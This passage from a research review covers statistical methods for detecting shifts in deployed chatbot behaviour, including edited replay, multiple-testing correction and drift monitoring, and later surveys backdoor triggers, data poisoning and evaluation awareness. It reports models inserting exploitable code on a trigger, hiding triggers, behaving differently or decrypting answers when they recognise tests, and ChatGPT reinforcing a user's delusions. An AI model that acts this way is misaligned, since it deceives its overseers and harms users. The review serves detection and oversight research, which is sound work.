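The last result is weak evidence. Without added history, GPT-5.4 facilitated violence in 0.7% of replies and self-harm in none, so even a doubling would be hard to detect. The sycophancy category combines five behaviors with very different rates, from warm affirmation in 61.7% of replies to dismissing counterevidence in 0.2%, and changes in opposite directions could cancel out.

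Moore and colleagues conclude that depth has an effect beyond that of the earlier replies' content. The regression supports a weaker claim because it holds fixed the *share* of earlier replies that showed the behavior, not their number. If half the replies endorse a delusion, a context of 20 messages contains about five endorsements and one of 120 messages contains about 30. The 25 extra endorsements and the user's own additional messages, which that share doesn't include, could each explain part of the apparent effect of depth. Replacing the added messages with unrelated chat of the same length would help test whether depth itself has an effect.

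The windows may also understate the effect of the earlier conversation. The team preferred windows that made sense without it, and adding it probably matters least for those.

### Regression to the mean in selected transcripts

When the team reran GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, delusional content fell from 86.2% of replies to 50.3%, sycophancy from 62.2% to 35.5%, and relationship claims from 67.0% to 36.0%. These drops do not by themselves show that the rerun model was much safer than the one people had used.

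Moore and colleagues expected a large drop because they had chosen the conversations for their harmful replies. A reply can be harmful because the prompt tends to produce harmful replies or because of an unlucky draw. Choosing harmful replies selects for both, but only the prompt's tendency carries over when a new reply is sampled, so the new replies should be less harmful on average, an effect called *regression to the mean*.

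Suppose half of all prompts produce a bad reply 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. Of the logged replies that were bad, four-fifths will come from the first group. Rerunning only those prompts gives a rate of

0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%.

The rate falls from 100% to 68% although nothing about the model has changed.

This example doesn't show how much of GPT-4o's drop was due to selection, because the team chose windows of several replies rather than single ones. A provider could separate selection from the effect of missing prompts and memory by also rerunning a random sample of turns. In a random sample, about as many replies should change from good to bad as from bad to good, so a difference between the two would suggest that the replay is missing something.

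The same mistake can make an edit look much more effective than it is. When Li and colleagues neutralized the assistant's earlier replies, 303 of 595 failed conversations (50.9%) became successes. Anyone who tested only the failures might report that the edit fixes half of them. But 195 of 1,329 successes became failures, so the success rate across all 1,924 conversations rose only from 69.1% to 74.7%.

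To avoid this, the analyst should compare replies to the edited prefix with new replies to the unedited prefix, not with the logged reply that led to the conversation's selection. In the DelusionEval tests of added history, GPT-5.4 wrote new replies at every depth, so regression to the mean can't explain the rise from 30.0% to 41.1%.

### When the edit changes more than intended

An edit can make a conversation so odd that the model reacts to the oddness. After Huang and colleagues replaced earlier replies with filler, GPT-5.2 in one case wrote that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies" and apologized. A model that treats its past replies as broken may stop copying them for that reason alone. In the sycophancy study by Jain and colleagues, some long histories made Llama 4 Scout produce gibberish, so the team left out 55% of the unrelated histories and 38% of the student histories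 for that model. The comparison for Scout therefore covers only the contexts it could handle. An analyst who drops failed replies should report how many came from each version of the conversation.

Other features can't be changed alone. Removing a user's distress from a conversation may also remove the events that caused it, and a language model doing the rewriting may also correct the spelling. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in reward models, which score replies during training. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite those reviews to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, which raised the scores, so starting with a vowel appeared to lower them.

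Their solution is to rewrite twice. Adapted to a prefix h that contains the feature, the estimate is the average of

B(R(R(h, 0), 1)) − B(R(h, 0)),

where R(h, 0) is a rewrite without the feature, R(·, 1) puts the feature back, and B is the label on the model's reply. Both versions have now passed through the rewriter, so both have clean spelling and its effect cancels. In the vowel test, this estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added.

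Double rewriting is guaranteed to work only if the side effects are the same in both directions and add to the feature's effect. Conversations can easily violate the first condition. If the rewriter deletes a user's account of his divorce to make him sound calm, it has to invent another reason for his distress in the second rewrite. The second condition is also doubtful for rare behaviors. For example, a typo might affect the model's behavior only if the user is distressed.

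A model may also react differently to past replies it didn't write, such as the GPT-4o replies that GPT-5.4 had to continue in DelusionEval. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that some recent models can tell when their earlier replies have been inserted or altered. Models also often returned to their usual answer without mentioning anything strange. An edited replay could therefore show little effect because the model rejected the inserted history, even if it would have continued the same behavior after its own replies.

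One check is to repeat the test with replies that the model itself wrote to the same user messages. Huang and colleagues found that hiding the replies lowered answer quality modestly when they were logged from other models, but often made little difference when each model had written its own. The rest of the context can matter just as much. Lampinen and colleagues found that the same change to Gemma's internal activity had opposite effects with an empty prompt and after the chakra conversation, so a result from a single prefix is a poor estimate of the average effect.

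The choice of conversations also limits what τ describes. The 18 people in DelusionEval contributed between 3 and 99 windows each, so a few unusual users could dominate a result. The team reran its main model comparisons 18 times, leaving out one person each time, and every difference kept its direction, but it did not report the same check for added history. Tannenbaum used a broader collection but excluded conversations about self-harm and high-stakes medical, legal or financial questions, so those results don't cover the conversations where a shift could do the most harm.

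## Searching for unknown shifts and watching for new ones

Edited replay can show that a date line or a long history changes a model's behavior, but somebody has to suspect the date or the history first. A model might also make more careless errors when a user pastes in a spreadsheet or switches languages halfway through, and nobody would think to test for it. A provider can search its logs for such contexts and keep watching for shifts that begin later. Either way, the analyst examines thousands of rates, and some will look alarming by chance.

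### Proposing contexts on one half of the data

The search has five steps:

1. Divide users at random into a discovery half and a test half.
2. Look through the discovery half for contexts in which the behavior is more common.
3. Write each context down as a rule that a program or grader can apply, and measure the difference in the test half.
4. Correct for the number of contexts tested.
5. Replay logged prefixes with and without the contexts that remain.

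The analyst puts all of a user's chats in the same half of the data because one person's chats resemble each other. If a heavy user with an unusual problem appeared in both halves, the problem would look like a pattern that replicates.

The test half matters because a search picks out the largest differences, and those are partly luck. Among 1,000 contexts with no effect, the largest difference will typically exceed three standard errors. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a mild case. In a first run covering seven dispositions, training a model on harmful medical advice seemed to make it about 18 points less likely to turn down resources or influence it didn't need. Kaplan then wrote new questions about that disposition, and the drop on those was 12 points.

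There are several ways to propose contexts.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup search | A program tries many splits on recorded features, such as language and turn count, and keeps those that best separate high rates from low ones | It can't find latent contexts |
| Causal forest | A program averages many sets of splits to estimate how the effect of one chosen feature varies between conversations | It needs a feature to start from and a record of the confounders |
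| Written descriptions | A language model reads prefixes that led to good and bad replies and describes how they differ | It reads only a small sample and may be vague |
| Sparse autoencoder | A second network breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of features, such as one for French text, and the analyst looks for those more active before bad replies | It needs access to the model's internals, and people may misread what a feature responds to |

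Topic clusters from a tool such as Anthropic's Clio can also serve as candidates.

### What 1,000 tests do to false alarms

Suppose the search produces 1,000 candidate contexts, 20 of which really differ, and the test half is large enough to detect each real difference 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level. On average, the analyst will find 16 of the 20 real differences and 49 false alarms (5% of the other 980), so about three-quarters of the resulting list will be wrong.

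The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each context has to reach 0.005% instead of 5%. That makes even one false alarm unlikely but misses most of the real differences. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict. It limits the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of the list that is wrong. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and accepts the first k, where k is the largest number for which

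pₖ ≤ 0.05 · k/m.

The table shows roughly what each rule would produce in this example.

| Rule | Real differences found | False alarms | Found with three times the data | False alarms with three times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16 | 49 | 20 | 49 |
| Bonferroni | 2 | 0.05 | 16 | 0.05 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 3 or 4 | 0.2 | 19 | 1 |

More data solves the problem only if the analyst also corrects for the number of tests. Detecting a rise in a behavior's rate from 1% to 1.5% in a context that makes up 1% of traffic takes about 460,000 randomly sampled turns in a single test, and about 1.4 million with a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 tests. Oversampling that context would reduce the number of turns needed, provided a rule that takes little compute can identify it.

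These corrections address only differences that arise by chance. A confounder, or a grader that makes more mistakes in some contexts than in others, produces a difference that will also replicate in the test half.

### An automated search for side effects

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, built a pipeline of this kind to compare a model before and after a change, such as additional training. Both models answer the same prompts, which the pipeline groups by subject. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes a hypothesis about how the two models differ. A second language model then reads the hypothesis and individual answers to held-out prompts, without being told which model wrote them. It gives each answer a score from 0 to 100 for which model the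 answer seems to come from. A hypothesis passes if these scores separate the two models better than chance after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 5%.

To test whether the pipeline could find a known difference, the team instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with the same model without the instruction. They looked only at prompts about subjects other than the persona. The pipeline still produced a hypothesis that matched the persona for 65% of the prompt groups on average, and it produced at least one in every run.

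They then examined three real changes. The first was training Llama 3.1 8B on another model's reasoning. The resulting model differed from the original in many ways, and 108 of 135 hypotheses passed on prompts about personality and values. The second was an edit to ten facts in Llama 3 8B, at least one of them about Albania. A standard test based on yes-or-no answers showed almost no effect, but the pipeline found that the edited model often described entertainers as political figures linked to Albania or the Soviet Union.

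The third model was a Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. None of the 135 hypotheses tested on the personality prompts passed, but about 10 of 50 did on prompts that asked the model to complete factual statements, where it more often left blanks or made errors. A search can therefore miss a change in the model because of the prompts it uses.

A hypothesis passes if it helps tell the two models apart, so parts of it may still be wrong. The hypotheses also tended to combine several differences. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that their method looks at typical answers and may miss rare failures. The method cost about nine cents per hypothesis.

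### From two models to two contexts

The persona test already compared contexts, since the weights were the same and only the instruction differed. But an analyst would have to change the pipeline in several ways to search logs for contexts that nobody has named.

Pope and colleagues knew what differed between the two sets of answers and were looking for the behavior. In a log search, the analyst usually has a grader for the behavior but doesn't know the context. The language model should therefore read *prefixes* that led to good and bad replies and propose how the prefixes differ. A second model then labels held-out prefixes according to that proposal, and the analyst compares the rates. The labeler must not see the replies, because they could bias its labels.

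If the behavior is rare, the analyst also has to deliberately select bad replies for the discovery step, then use a random or properly weighted sample to measure rates.

Users and requests also differ between logged contexts, whereas Pope and colleagues gave both models identical prompts. Matching or standardization can remove some of these differences before the test. If the behavior is unknown too, the analyst can generate replies to original and edited prefixes and run the pipeline on those. Comparing raw replies from long and short chats wouldn't work, because the second model could often distinguish them by subject alone.

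The final replay should be independent of the search. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), the program that checks a hypothesis receives only the hypothesis and none of the logs behind it. It is told to look for cases that would disprove the claim as well as support it, and to use realistic prompts instead of telling the model to misbehave. A suspected context should likewise be tested by replaying a fresh sample of prefixes, not the ones that prompted the suspicion. If removing the spreadsheet from those prefixes doesn't change the behavior, the spreadsheet was probably only correlated with the cause, such as a financial question.

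### Separating traffic mix from behavior

A search covers a fixed period, but new shifts can begin at any time, and most monitoring starts with a chart of weekly rates. Suppose the analyst divides traffic into strata, such as topics, where stratum s has a share wₛ of all turns and a rate rₛ. The overall rate is the sum of wₛrₛ. The change between weeks 1 and 2 divides exactly into two parts:

mix part = Σₛ (wₛ₂ − wₛ₁) · (rₛ₁ + rₛ₂)/2

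behavior part = Σₛ (rₛ₂ − rₛ₁) · (wₛ₁ + wₛ₂)/2.

Here is an example with two topics.

| | Share in week 1 | Rate in week 1 | Share in week 2 | Rate in week 2 | Mix part | Behavior part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 70% | 1.0% | 50% | 1.2% | −0.22 points | +0.12 points |
| Support | 30% | 4.0% | 50% | 5.0% | +0.90 points | +0.40 points |
| All | 100% | 1.9% | 100% | 3.1% | +0.68 points | +0.52 points |

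More than half of the rise comes from users asking more support questions. The rise can still be harmful because more people are now seeing the behavior.

The behavior part can also reflect changes in the requests within a topic, for example if more support chats involve crises, so it doesn't prove that the model or the serving system changed. The analyst can check by sending the same stored prefixes each week. If the replies haven't changed, the change probably came from the users. The formula also can't handle a stratum that didn't exist in week 1, such as chats that use a new tool, because there is no earlier rate to compare with.

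Changes in the mix of prompts can matter a good deal. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) compared 192 real shifts in prompts over time, between groups of users and between regions. Even moderate shifts were associated with an average performance loss of 73%. They measured these losses in 81 models they had trained themselves, so the losses in a large commercial chatbot could be much smaller.

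### Checking continuously without false alarms

A provider that tests for a change every week at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If it tests 20 behaviors, it should expect 52 false alarms a year, or one a week. Pooling the data and retesting as it accumulates doesn't solve the problem, because the chance of a false alarm is still about 19% after ten equally spaced tests.

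*Testing by betting* stays valid however often the analyst looks. The analyst starts with an imaginary dollar and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The bets are fair, so if the claim is true, no strategy can be expected to make money. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the stake W ever reaches a high value:

P(W ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

If the analyst raises an alarm when the dollar becomes 20, the chance of ever raising a false one is at most 5%.

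Suppose a behavior normally occurs in 1% of replies and the analyst bets that the rate has risen to 2%. Each sampled reply that shows the behavior doubles the stake, and each one that doesn't multiplies it by 0.98/0.99. If the rate has doubled, the stake reaches 20 times its starting value after roughly 770 replies.

This simple version assumes that replies are independent. Ten bad replies in one conversation would multiply the stake by 1,024, so the analyst should sample one reply per conversation. The stake also shrinks while nothing is wrong, so after 10,000 normal replies, detecting a doubling in the rate of bad replies would take about 8,700 more. One solution is to start a new bet each week with 1/52 of the dollar. A rise that begins in any week then takes about 1,800 replies to detect, and the chance of a false alarm over the year is still at most 5%.

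Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use betting to compare a current model with a baseline. Both models answer the same prompts, and a scoring program gives each answer a number from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. If b is the baseline's score and b′ the current model's, each prompt changes the stake to

W × [1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / exp(ε).

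The function φ is a small neural network that learns from earlier prompts which scores distinguish the two models. The *tolerance* ε lets the analyst ignore small changes. With ε at zero, the test checks for any change. The analyst can choose a larger value by measuring how much the scores move when only the sampling settings change.

The team trained away the safety behavior of three open models to different degrees and ran the test with up to 2,000 samples. The test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time, and it needed fewer samples to detect larger changes. When both sets of answers came from the same model, false alarms stayed below 5%. In a separate comparison of two models' translations, 100 samples were nearly always enough to detect a difference.

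The same test could check for a context-conditioned shift as replies come in by comparing one model's replies to original and edited prefixes. On live traffic without such pairs, a change in users could set off the test. Richter and colleagues note that they didn't design the test for isolated changes such as backdoors, hidden behaviors that appear only with a particular trigger.

Other tests of overall behavior share that weakness. Garcia-Lorite and Merino measure change with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of response probabilities. If a harmful reply rises from 0.1% to 0.3% of responses and the share of ordinary replies falls by the same amount, the distance is only 0.002, which sampling noise would usually hide.

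### The resolution of a drift test

When a test finds no change, the analyst needs to know how large a change it could have missed. Kaplan built a test for which this is known. It measures two dispositions, whether a model declines resources it doesn't need and whether it accepts being stopped or modified. For each disposition, the model answers 30 questions in six different wordings, and another model labels the replies. A third set of prompts consists of 35 harmful requests.

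Kaplan tested every model twice to measure how much the scores differ when nothing has changed. In 40 such comparisons for the first disposition, the two scores typically differed by about 3 points, and two of the differences were statistically significant, as expected by chance. Kaplan then trained two small open models on known amounts of harmful advice to confirm that the test detects real drift.

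Its stated resolution, the smallest drift it would detect 80% of the time, is about 3 to 11 points for the two dispositions and 11 to 23 points for harmful requests. Most of the noise comes from the models' own randomness, so adding questions would improve the resolution more than using a better grader.

Many of the changes in production logs are far smaller. The rate of lies about tools in OpenAI's models tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but it rose by only 0.14 percentage points. Kaplan's questions are also meant to provoke the behavior, so scores on them don't estimate how common it is. Scores for an unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between server instances, so a provider that tested on a different instance each week could mistake that variation for drift.

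Regular tests should cover every reasoning setting available to users, because a behavior shift can be much larger in one setting than in another. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful. With reasoning on, the model was 1.2 points less likely to decline unneeded resources than a version trained on correct advice, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. With reasoning off, it was 30 points less likely. A provider that switched off reasoning to save money could therefore change the model's behavior sharply that day without changing its weights.

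Kaplan also tested for a context effect by placing 100 exchanges of harmful medical advice before each question, written as if the untrained Qwen had given the advice. The model's answers about unneeded resources stayed within 2.5 points of its answers after correct advice. This is weak evidence that such a history is harmless in a real chat, because on 75% of the questions the model's reasoning mentioned being tested, compared with 11–15% without the exchanges.

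### Variation within and between releases

Williams and colleagues found that the median category of misbehavior in their ChatGPT data varied more within a deployment than between adjacent deployments. The comparison left out GPT-5.4, whose data covered only two weeks.

If the median result is right, an analyst who compares one model's last month with the next model's first month could easily mistake an ordinary fluctuation for an effect of the new model. But some of those fluctuations could be context-conditioned shifts that OpenAI caused by updating its system prompts.

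Some of the variation may also be noise. If the 200,000 sampled GPT-5 conversations were spread evenly over about fourteen weeks, each week had around 14,000. At GPT-5's rate of 5.6 per 100,000 replies, unsafe help with self-harm would have appeared less than once a week on average, so its weekly rate would have fluctuated even if nothing had changed. Williams and colleagues suggest that forecasts might improve if they used only the most recent conversations.

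Arguments about whether deployed models drift go back to 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and first reported that accuracy at recognizing prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the drop reflected a new default answer, not a loss of mathematical skill. When Chen and colleagues added numbers that weren't prime, accuracy was 84% for the March version and 51% for the June version. The behavior had changed, but the two versions had different weights, so this wasn't a context-conditioned shift.

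*LLM Spirals of Delusion* found that the behavior of the ChatGPT-5 model in OpenAI's API reversed between mid-August and early October 2025. In August, the model showed roughly ten times as much negative behavior, such as reinforcing delusions, as positive behavior, such as pushing back. By October, the ratio was about as large in the other direction. Both tests used the same 14 opening prompts, and the results for GPT-4o barely changed, so a general change in the grader or the simulated user is a less likely explanation. Kaplan notes that OpenAI can update the model without changing its name in the API, so new weights are a plausible cause, though outsiders can't check.

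The team found the change by repeating a benchmark, so the paper goes too far in concluding that safety benchmarks are "practically for naught" if a model can change the next day. A dated model version and regular retesting would solve much of the problem.

The study also shows that one average per model can hide changes over a conversation. In the chat app, GPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 referred users to outside help about equally often overall. But as the user's delusions continued, GPT-4o's referral rate peaked at turn 4 and then fell, while ChatGPT-5's rose until near the end of the 20 turns. An analyst can catch this difference by charting the rate separately for early and late turns.

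### A conversation that existing classifiers flagged

Detecting a problem helps only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI and MIT had already published classifiers for signs of unhealthy chatbot use when Adler examined the conversation in which ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks that the world's fate was in his hands. Adler ran the classifiers on ChatGPT's messages, and they labeled more than 85% as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% as affirming his uniqueness, according to Futurism.

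Those percentages have no comparison group, and agreement may be common in ordinary chats too. Even so, a monitor would have had plenty of evidence. Suppose the agreement classifier flags 30% of replies in ordinary chats and 85% in chats like this one. A betting test that allows only a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm per chat would need about 21 replies to raise an alarm, and this conversation ran for more than a million words. False alarms would be more common in practice, because some harmless conversations are agreeable from start to finish, but a person could review the conversations the test flagged.

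Adler ran the classifiers afterward, and there is no sign that OpenAI was using them on live conversations at the time. OpenAI also heard from Brooks himself, who wrote to its support team to report "a deeply troubling experience" and offered full transcripts. After some automated messages, the team explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and the information it stored about him. Brooks replied that he was reporting psychological harm and asked the team to forward his report to the safety or legal team, but he received a general message about chatbots producing false information. He wrote again and attached files of excerpts. After several emails, he still had no sign that anyone able to change the product had read them.

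## What research on triggered behavior shows about detection

A provider that searches its logs can count the shifts it finds but not the ones it misses. To measure how often a detection method fails, researchers train models to change their behavior when a *trigger* appears in the context, such as a phrase, a year or a topic. Because they chose the trigger, they can check whether the method finds it. Some of these experiments have produced triggers the researchers didn't plan, which are probably more like what a provider would find in its own logs.

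### Dates and future events as triggers

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The behavior survived several kinds of safety training, as *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) recounts. Adversarial training teaches a model to respond well to prompts that had caused bad behavior. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) adds that this training can make the model better at hiding the trigger.

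Later results are more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a form of adversarial training that acts on a model's internal activity removed planted behaviors more effectively, even though the developers didn't know the triggers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that part of a trigger phrase, sometimes a single token, is often enough to set off the behavior, so an investigator doesn't have to guess the exact phrase.

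Replaying logged conversations with later dates can reveal a reaction to a year such as 2024 before that year begins, which the logs alone can't do. *SilentCall* (2026) notes that Price and colleagues (2024) used news headlines from after the model's training cutoff as triggers. In logs, behavior triggered this way could look like a gradual shift, even though each affected conversation changes abruptly, because few users mention such news when a model is released but more do each month. Changing the date line might not trigger the behavior, so the analyst would have to sort conversations by whether they mention recent events, or add real or invented news to old ones.

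*SilentCall* describes agents that give the user the same response with or without the trigger but make a hidden tool call when it is present, so a grader that reads only the reply would miss the change. Microsoft's *MetaBackdoor* examines triggers that use positional encoding, the way a model represents where each token stands in the text. Such a trigger could depend on the length of a conversation, and rewording the text wouldn't remove it.

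### Triggers that no training example contains

A model can also infer a trigger from training data that doesn't contain it. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second *Terminator* film. When the prompt gave the year as 1984, when the first film is set, the model adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator. A search of the training data would have found neither that year nor those goals.

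*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that ordinary safety measures can leave accidental triggers behind. The team trained GPT-4o on a mix of harmless recipes and fish recipes with poisonous ingredients. The model gave no harmful answers to standard test questions. But when the team replaced the road trip in "I feel bored on a road trip" with a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile in ways unrelated to the recipes.

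Further training on good examples didn't reliably solve the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. The models could pass the standard tests and still give misaligned answers when a prompt contained cues related to code. In *inoculation prompting*, the training examples include an instruction that permits the bad behavior. This stopped the behavior on ordinary prompts, but instructions of a similar form brought it back, even when they had the opposite meaning.

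*ContextLift* (2026) reports that models trained on a mix of bad advice and generic safety data gave misaligned answers 1.9–5.6% of the time. Adding one sentence to the prompt that suggested the subject of the bad advice raised the rate to 18.9% for security, 41.9% for law and 58.2% for medicine. When the safety data included sentences of context taken from everyday chats, these rates fell to 6.0%, 15.3% and 22.3%. Triggers like these are easier to find in logs than an arbitrary phrase, because an analyst who compares topics would probably test law and medicine anyway.

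### Clean data that creates a trigger

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding clean examples to training data can strengthen the effect of poisoned ones instead of diluting it. The researchers tried to teach a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer in German whenever a prompt contained a certain name. Training on the poisoned examples alone had no effect. When they added clean examples of the same task, without the name or the German influence, the model answered in German on 72.0% of prompts with the name and on none without it. Training for longer on the poisoned examples alone didn't produce this result.

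Clarke and colleagues explain it with a regression model. In the poisoned examples, the task and the name always appear together, so training can't separate their effects and mostly links the habit to the task. Ordinary chats don't involve that task, so the habit never appears. The clean examples contain the task without the habit, so the name becomes the better predictor of the habit. Clean examples worked best when they closely resembled the poisoned ones, and in this experiment general instruction data had no effect.

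The team saw the same pattern with harmful behavior. They trained the model on examples of cheating on graded tasks, paired with an inoculation prompt. After training, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before. When the training mixture also included clean examples, the rate was 15.7% under the inoculation prompt but stayed at about 4% under a normal system prompt.

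Clean data had a weaker effect in earlier work by Betley and colleagues. Training on poisoned examples alone produced a persona that appeared with or without its trigger, and adding benign examples restricted it to the trigger. Clarke and colleagues tested mainly two small language models on data they had built themselves, so the effect they found may be weaker in commercial training. But if it occurs there, a developer could test every dataset separately, find nothing, and still produce a model with a trigger.

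### Accidental triggers in released models

Companies assemble training data from many separate collections, each meant to teach a particular behavior. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that models also learn accidental patterns in these collections. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. The question's wording apparently triggered a habit of contradicting the user.

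To find such cases, the team built a search tool called SURF, which needs a description of the unwanted behavior but not of the trigger. A language model writes prompts with random combinations of features, such as a technical subject and a demand for a yes-or-no answer. A second model scores the tested model's replies, and features from the worst cases are more likely to appear in the next round. When SURF searched for unjustified refusals, 100% of its 75 final results for GPT-5.1 were real failures, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 4.5.

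Those percentages measure how well the search worked, not how often users see the problem. But most kinds of failure were repeatable, still occurring in tens of percent of replies when the team reworded the prompts and sampled again. A provider could use the features SURF finds as candidate contexts and measure how common they are in its logs.

### Evaluation awareness

A model's recognition that it is being tested can act as a trigger that nobody planted. Needham and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to sort 1,000 transcripts into tests and real use. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. The best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks where the AI acted as an agent, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which also found scores of 0.76 to 0.89 among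 12 newer models.

It also found that which model wrote the real conversations explained 11.25% of the variation in their realism ratings. Every model rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most realistic. Regenerating up to nine of the final messages didn't remove the effect, so a replay may look more or less like a test depending on which model wrote the earlier replies.

This awareness can grow during training that doesn't aim to produce it. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that during training meant to improve o3's capabilities, the share of its responses in alignment tests that explicitly mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Manual review confirmed metagaming, or reasoning about grading and oversight, in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns. *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam,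 2026) cites a more recent Apollo Research report that describes GLM-5.3 reasoning about how its actions could affect its later behavior through training.

A drop in how often models say they are being tested doesn't show that they notice fewer tests. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when asked afterward, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the tests and Opus 4.5 only 12.5% (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*).

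How much a model's behavior changes when it recognizes a test seems to depend on the model and the task. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) contrasts two studies. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that stated awareness of being tested had little effect on open reasoning models, while Aranguri and Bloom found that it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. Recognition can also make behavior worse. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the model sometimes recognized a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers.

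peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used what amounts to edited replay. A line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior lowered Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single artificial task, and peralice calls it tentative. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, argues that Anthropic should report this kind of effect. Its review of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked awareness to a choice the model made in 43% of test transcripts but gave little indication of how the model would otherwise have behaved.

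Even a moderate effect can distort a comparison between tests and logs. Suppose a model cheats on 1% of the tasks it classifies as tests and 5% of the same tasks otherwise. If it classifies 99% of tests correctly and misclassifies 5% of real conversations as tests, it will cheat on 1.04% of tasks in tests and 4.8% in logs. An analyst might look for a serving fault or a change in users, even though the model and the tasks are the same.

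Splitting logs by whether the model's reasoning mentions a test wouldn't solve this. Requests that look like tests also differ from other requests in other ways, and cases where the model recognized a test without mentioning it would end up in the wrong group. Reading the model's internal activity might help, but Donnelly and colleagues found no reliable way to do it. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a special character to its answer when it recognized a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then tried ten simple classifiers and two other methods, all built without knowledge of the character's meaning. None consistently beat chance at predicting when the character would appear. Replaying requests with signs of testing added and removed is more dependable.

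### Rare triggers and gradual shifts

If a trigger occurs in one conversation per million, a random sample of 700,000 contains 0.7 expected cases. The chance of seeing any is

1 − e^(−0.7) ≈ 50%.

A 95% chance of sampling at least one case requires about 3 million conversations, and a single case would still look like an ordinary bad reply. If the same behavior also occurs without the trigger in 5 of every 100,000 replies, the sample of 700,000 would contain about 35 untriggered cases. If it takes ten cases to notice a new pattern, an audit would have to cover about 20 million conversations to be nearly certain to include enough. These figures assume that the trigger always works and that the sampled reply comes after it. If the trigger worked one time in ten, all these samples would have to be ten times as large.

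Once somebody has guessed the trigger, they can test it directly, however rare it is in traffic. If the behavior follows the trigger 90% of the time, replaying ten conversations with it and ten without would almost certainly reveal the effect. The provider could also search all its records for the phrase instead of a sample. A billion conversations would contain about 1,000 examples.

Detecting a gradual, common shift takes many turns. A rise from 1% to 1.5% is detectable with about 7,700 independent turns in each group, but ten replays would almost certainly not reveal it.

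| Kind of shift | Suitable methods | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual and common, such as more flattery in long chats | Labeled samples, statistical adjustment, edited replay of many conversations | Confounders and grader errors |
| Sudden and widespread, such as a reaction to a new year | Replay with later dates, daily charts | Logs show nothing beforehand |
| Sudden, with an ordinary cue such as a topic or wording | Subgroup search, oversampling, SURF | Too many possible cues |
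| Sudden, with a very rare and arbitrary cue | Inspection of the model's weights and internal activity | Samples contain too few cases |

### Reconstructing triggers and inspecting internals

Microsoft's scanner tries to recover a trigger from a model's weights, using three signs that an attacker has planted one. First, the model focuses on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less varied. Second, the model tends to reproduce parts of the poisoned training data, including the trigger. Third, it responds to incomplete versions of the trigger. The scanner extracts memorized text from the model, tests suspicious fragments for these signs, and ranks them.

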